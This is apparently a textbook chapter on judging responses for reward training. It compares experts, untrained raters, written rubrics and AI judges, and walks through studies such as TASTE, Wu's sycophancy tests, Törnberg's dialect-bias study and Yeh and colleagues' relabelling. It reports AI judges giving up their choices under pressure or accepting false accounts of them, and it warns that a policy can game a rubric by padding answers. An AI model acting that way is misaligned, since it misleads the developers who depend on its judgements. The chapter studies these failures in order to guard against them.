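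Experts' extra knowledge helps most when a question has a right answer. In the study of statistics marking, the instructor was more consistent than any of the four undergraduates. When nobody knows the right answer, experts may agree with each other only slightly more often than people who guess.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked ten AI safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience to judge 135 proposals for new safety research. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, had written three proposals for each of 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody has designed a test for. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

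Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair, so that agreement between partners who had persuaded each other did not count. The table shows how often the preferences matched, with the number of comparisons in brackets.

| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% (123) | 46% (114) |
| Medium | 49% (171) | 42% (174) |
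| Strong | 59% (76) | 68% (65) |
| All | 53% (370) | 49% (353) |

Overall, agreement did not rise after discussion. Among confident judgements it rose by nine points, which could easily be chance in samples this small. The paper emphasises a rise from 53% to 68%, where guessing would give 50%, but this compares all the judgements before discussion with only the confident fifth afterwards. The discussions did uncover ordinary mistakes, such as misreading a proposal, and real disputes about whether a technique would work.

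If one proposal in each pair really is better and researchers make independent mistakes, 53% agreement means each researcher picks the better one about 62% of the time (0.62² + 0.38² = 0.53). A single expert label can therefore be weak evidence. Lack of time may be part of the reason, since each researcher had 90 minutes to judge 15 proposals on their own, or six minutes per proposal.

Experts can also favour particular techniques. When Baig and colleagues showed AI models examples of the researchers' choices, the models often based their predictions on which techniques a particular researcher seemed to like. Some of these patterns may not be real, because the examples didn't reliably improve the predictions. Experts may also be poor judges of what a beginner will understand. A pharmacist who reads "contraindicated" every day may not notice that a patient would have to look it up.

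To find out whether experts are worth their cost, a designer can have experts and untrained raters judge the same responses, then measure agreement within and between the groups. Suppose that on questions about doses, pharmacists choose the right response 95% of the time and untrained raters choose it only 20% of the time because they share a mistaken belief. Two pharmacists would then agree on about 90% of pairs of responses and two untrained raters on 68%, but a pharmacist and an untrained rater would agree on only 23%. Each group looks fairly reliable on its own, and only the comparison between them reveals the problem. On a question about clarity, the pharmacists might split evenly while 80% of untrained raters prefer the same response, and the untrained raters' preference is the better guide if the answers are for the public.

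### Turning written criteria into a reward

A developer can also replace the overall choice with a list of criteria, often called a rubric, and give each criterion a number of points. A person, a program or an AI judge decides which criteria a response meets, and the reward is

reward = points earned / most points available

Suppose a user with high blood pressure asks whether coffee is good for them. Response A explains in 180 words that caffeine can raise blood pressure for a few hours and suggests measuring the effect at home. Response B gives the same explanation in 40 words and suggests nothing.

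| Criterion | Points | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains the short-term effect on blood pressure | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Suggests measuring it or asking a doctor | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Uses fewer than 100 words | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Says coffee can replace medicine | −8 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward | | 0.8 | 0.7 |

In a common form of training, the policy writes several responses to the same prompt, and the algorithm makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The average here is 0.75, so training makes A more likely. The reward does not depend on a Bradley-Terry model of people's choices, and the developer can see on which criterion B lost points.

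The result depends heavily on how many points each criterion is worth. If the suggestion is worth 1 point and brevity 4, A scores 0.6 and B scores 0.9, although neither response has changed. A pharmacist can say whether the explanation is correct, but users or their representatives are better placed to decide how much brevity should count.

A list also covers only what its author thought of. A response that met all three positive criteria and then recommended ten cups a day would get full marks. A policy could also learn to add "ask your doctor" to every answer, because the sentence earns three points even when it isn't useful.

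One way to set the points for each item on the list is to collect some overall choices between responses and find the weights that best predict them. Fitting a few weights takes far fewer labels than training a reward model, but it again relies on human comparisons and any biases they contain. Overall judgements can also help check the list itself. Baig and colleagues asked for separate scores for a proposal's main idea and its approach, but took their labels from the overall score.

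Written criteria can also help AI judges. When Baig and colleagues gave models the same rubric as the researchers, the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 rose from 46% to 60%. The other four models gained between 1 and 15 percentage points.

But the models didn't always follow the rubric. Judges were not supposed to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. The models' explanations suggested that this decided 42% of their choices between proposals prompted by the same question, compared with 5% when the questions were different. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs affected, but that is a gain of about three pairs, so its size is uncertain. Still, it is safer to leave out information that an AI judge should ignore than to tell the judge to ignore it.

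### Can AI judges predict what experts prefer?

To test AI judges, Baig and colleagues selected 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart and felt strongly confident about after discussion. They estimate that other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal 77% of the time. This estimate combines scores from different people, because often no other researcher had scored both proposals. On the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%. Both figures are much higher than experts' agreement in general, because they cover only pairs on which an expert saw a clear difference.

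Fable 5 did best, choosing the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time. Other leading models scored as low as 41%. Each score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so most were indistinguishable from guessing. Thinking for longer helped Fable 5, which scored only 48% at its lowest effort setting. Reversing the order of the proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by as much as 25 percentage points.

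Errors in the researchers' labels explain only a little of the shortfall. If 77% agreement comes from two sources that are each right about 87% of the time, a perfect judge would match the labels about 87% of the time, and a judge that matches 60% of them would be right about 64% of the time. This assumes that every pair has a right answer and that the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the researchers'.

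Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions. That implies it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs, where the shared question seems to have interfered with its judgement. So a model can have some ability to judge research and still fail on a particular kind of comparison.

A commenter on the announcement of *TASTE* asked about web search and doubted that either side had enough resources to give a considered opinion. The 77% is an estimate of how much experts agree. It doesn't measure how often they are right, because nobody yet knows which proposals would have led to the best research.

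Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on this test, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. A developer therefore can't assume that an AI judge that excels on general tests will also predict experts' opinions well.

### Do AI judges stand by their choices?

Wu found that people seldom objected when a response they had rejected was presented as their choice, and also tested 15 AI judges. Each judged 200 pairs of responses and explained its choices. In the next message, Wu calmly wrote as if the model had chosen the other response and asked what made that response stronger. Nine models went along with this at most 1.5% of the time. The other six did so between 4.1% and 33% of the time.

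In another condition, Wu correctly stated which response the model had chosen but pressed it to change that choice. Among the 13 models with usable results, the median model abandoned its choice in 91.4% of cases.

The first result doesn't show that AI judges have better memories than people, because the models' earlier answers and reasons were still in the conversation, whereas the people saw only one response and had to remember the other. When Wu had the models choose without giving reasons, four of them accepted the false claim significantly more often, including DeepSeek-R1, whose acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models almost never accepted the claim with or without reasons, so some could evidently work out their choice from the responses alone.

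In ordinary labelling, a developer records the judge's first answer and nobody argues with it, so the 91.4% doesn't mean that most of the judges' labels are wrong. The weakness matters if a reviewer asks the judge to reconsider, or if several AI judges debate before they vote. A judge that changes its answer after "Are you sure?" may be correcting a mistake or giving in, and its new explanation won't reliably show which. Asking again in a fresh conversation, with the responses in the opposite order, is a better check.

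The models were also more likely to accept a false account of their choice when their first preference had been weak. Human raters have trouble with close pairs too, so these pairs still need repeated judgements when AI judges replace people. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so a developer should repeat the test on any newer judge.

### Stereotypes that many models share

AI judges can be consistent and still biased. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (March 2026), Petter Törnberg gave 19 models short texts with the same content in mainstream English and in African American English. The models answered yes-or-no questions about each text. The table shows the average change in the share of "yes" answers when the text was in African American English.

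| Question | Change in "yes" answers | Models that leaned this way |
|---|---|---|
| Is the tone professional? | −77 points | 19 of 19 |
| Is the writer educated? | −69 points | 19 of 19 |
| Would you hire the writer? | −31 points | 19 of 19 |
| Is the writer intelligent? | −18 points | 16 of 19 |
| Is the text angry? | +15 points | 19 of 19 |
| Is the text toxic? | +9 points | 18 of 19 |

The drop for professional tone ranged from about 15 to 99 points, depending on the model. This arguably reflects a real convention in many workplaces, where "professional" often means "in mainstream English". That argument doesn't apply to intelligence, because a person's dialect is no evidence of it. The texts were only 15 introductions and 20 messages, so the size of the drops might differ with other writing, but their direction hardly varied.

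A separate experiment changed only the name of the person in a short biography. All 19 models were more willing to hire people with Black or Arab names than people with White names, by an average of 3 points for Black names and 8 for Arab names. Törnberg suggests that developers may have overcorrected when training their models not to discriminate by name, because that bias is easy to spot. The same models tended to rate people with Black names as less self-disciplined, by 6 points on average. A developer who tested only names and hiring would find no disadvantage and miss the 31-point drop for dialect.

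A vote among AI judges won't fix a bias they all share. Törnberg also warns that comparing their labels with a small set of human labels is unlikely to reveal it. The human labels may have the same bias, since crowdworkers in the experiment by Sap and colleagues called many tweets in this dialect offensive when they knew nothing about the speaker. The study itself had no human raters, so it can't show whether people would have done better on these texts. A developer can find out by giving the same matched pairs to people and AI judges.

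### Checking human labels against reward models

Some developers use models to look for human raters' mistakes instead of replacing the raters. Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, had eight highly ranked reward models score the responses in Anthropic's 2022 data and counted how many preferred the response the human rater had chosen.

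| Models that agreed with the rater | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|
| None | 7.1% |
| 1 to 3 | 18.7% |
| 4 to 7 | 37.2% |
| All 8 | 37.1% |

Yeh and colleagues conclude that more than a quarter of the labels are of doubtful quality. Some certainly look wrong. When a user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, the rater chose a response that suggested talking to the dog and letting it say what it needs over one that suggested a bed and toys.

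According to the paper's appendix, five of the eight models had been trained partly on the dataset they were checking, so they may have learned its raters' habits, including their mistakes. This makes them more likely to approve a label that reflects a common mistake, so the reported share of doubtful labels could be too low. It could also be too high, because the models could mark a label as doubtful when the rater had correctly resisted a common bias.

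Eight models also provide less evidence than eight independent people would. Six of them were trained on another dataset, UltraFeedback. Wu reports that a scoring bug in that dataset went unnoticed for months, and that correcting the ratings changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples. Some of the six may have used a corrected version, but an error in shared training data can affect several models at once. Reward models may also agree because they respond to the same surface cues, such as length. In Wu's experiment, the correlation between a response's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 when half of them were reversed.

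Even rare shared mistakes matter if a developer uses the committee's judgements to change labels. Suppose all eight models are wrong, and the rater right, on 2% of pairs. If a developer reversed the 7.1% of labels with which no model agreed, more than a quarter of those changes would make a correct label wrong.

As a more independent check, Yeh and colleagues had three people relabel 160 pairs, 40 from each group, and allowed them to say that both responses were good or both bad. The more reward models had agreed with the original label, the more often the annotators did too. Where no model had agreed and most annotators also opposed the label, the researchers attributed 64% of cases to plain mistakes. They later treat this figure as the share of all human mistakes that were in that group, which the sample doesn't show.

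The relabelling also revealed problems that reward model scores can't show. In the harmlessness data, annotators often said that both responses were bad, but a reward model has to score one above the other. When annotators disagreed among themselves, the usual causes were different standards for what was good enough (37%), different criteria (29%) and questions of taste, such as what to do in San Diego (28%). A committee can't identify the right label for a question of taste, because the user might like either shopping or the zoo.

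Yeh and colleagues then cleaned the data. They reversed the labels that no model supported, removed the harmlessness pairs with one to three votes, and kept the rest. On 77 of 100 prompts, GPT-4o judged the response from a model trained on the cleaned data to be at least as good as the response from one trained on the original data. A ninth reward model scored the cleaned-data model 7.32 on average and the other model 5.30.

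This is evidence that cleaning helped, but other models did all the judging. The score was slightly higher still, at 7.40, when the researchers simply reversed every label with fewer than four votes. That method doesn't allow for differences in taste or for pairs where both responses are bad, but it moves the data closest to the committee's preferences, many of which another reward model is likely to share. A blind comparison of the two models' responses by people would be a better test.

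### Dividing the work

The table compares the four kinds of judge on three questions.

| | Which reply sounds colder? | Is this dose safe for a child with kidney disease? | Which safety research proposal is better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained raters | Can answer directly, if they resemble the users | Lack the knowledge | Lack the background |
| Experts | Have no advantage over other readers | A pharmacist can answer | Often disagree, especially when unsure |
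| Written criteria | Tend to miss the overall tone | Useful if a pharmacist writes them | Helped the best AI judge |
| AI judges | May react to dialect | Need testing against pharmacists | Matched experts 60% of the time at best |

No judge is best for every question, so a developer can split one judgement between several of them. For an assistant that answers questions about medicines, pharmacists could write the criteria for accuracy and decide which errors rule a response out. An AI judge, first tested on responses that pharmacists have already marked, could check whether each response mentions the required facts. Untrained raters could then say which of the acceptable responses is easiest to follow. Pharmacists then spend their time on criteria that apply to thousands of responses, and untrained raters don't have to guess whether a dose is correct.

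Reward models are also more useful for choosing which labels people should check than for changing labels. Yeh and colleagues suggest asking raters to look again when every model disagrees with them, and assigning more raters to pairs on which the models disagree, but did not test either idea. The second would save money on pairs where the models agree, but a mistake the models share would go unnoticed there, so the developer should also recheck a random sample of those pairs.

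With 10,000 labels and the proportions that Yeh and colleagues found, about 710 labels would match none of the eight models' choices, and about 3,700 would match all eight. The developer could have two new raters judge each of the 710 pairs and a random 200 of the 3,700. Those 1,820 extra judgements would cost $910 at 50 cents each. If the new raters overturned 10 of the 200 labels, the developer could expect about 185 wrong labels among the 3,700.

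The new raters should not see the original label or the models' verdict, because either could sway them. A pharmacist should recheck the labels on questions about doses, since two more untrained raters could easily repeat the first one's mistake.
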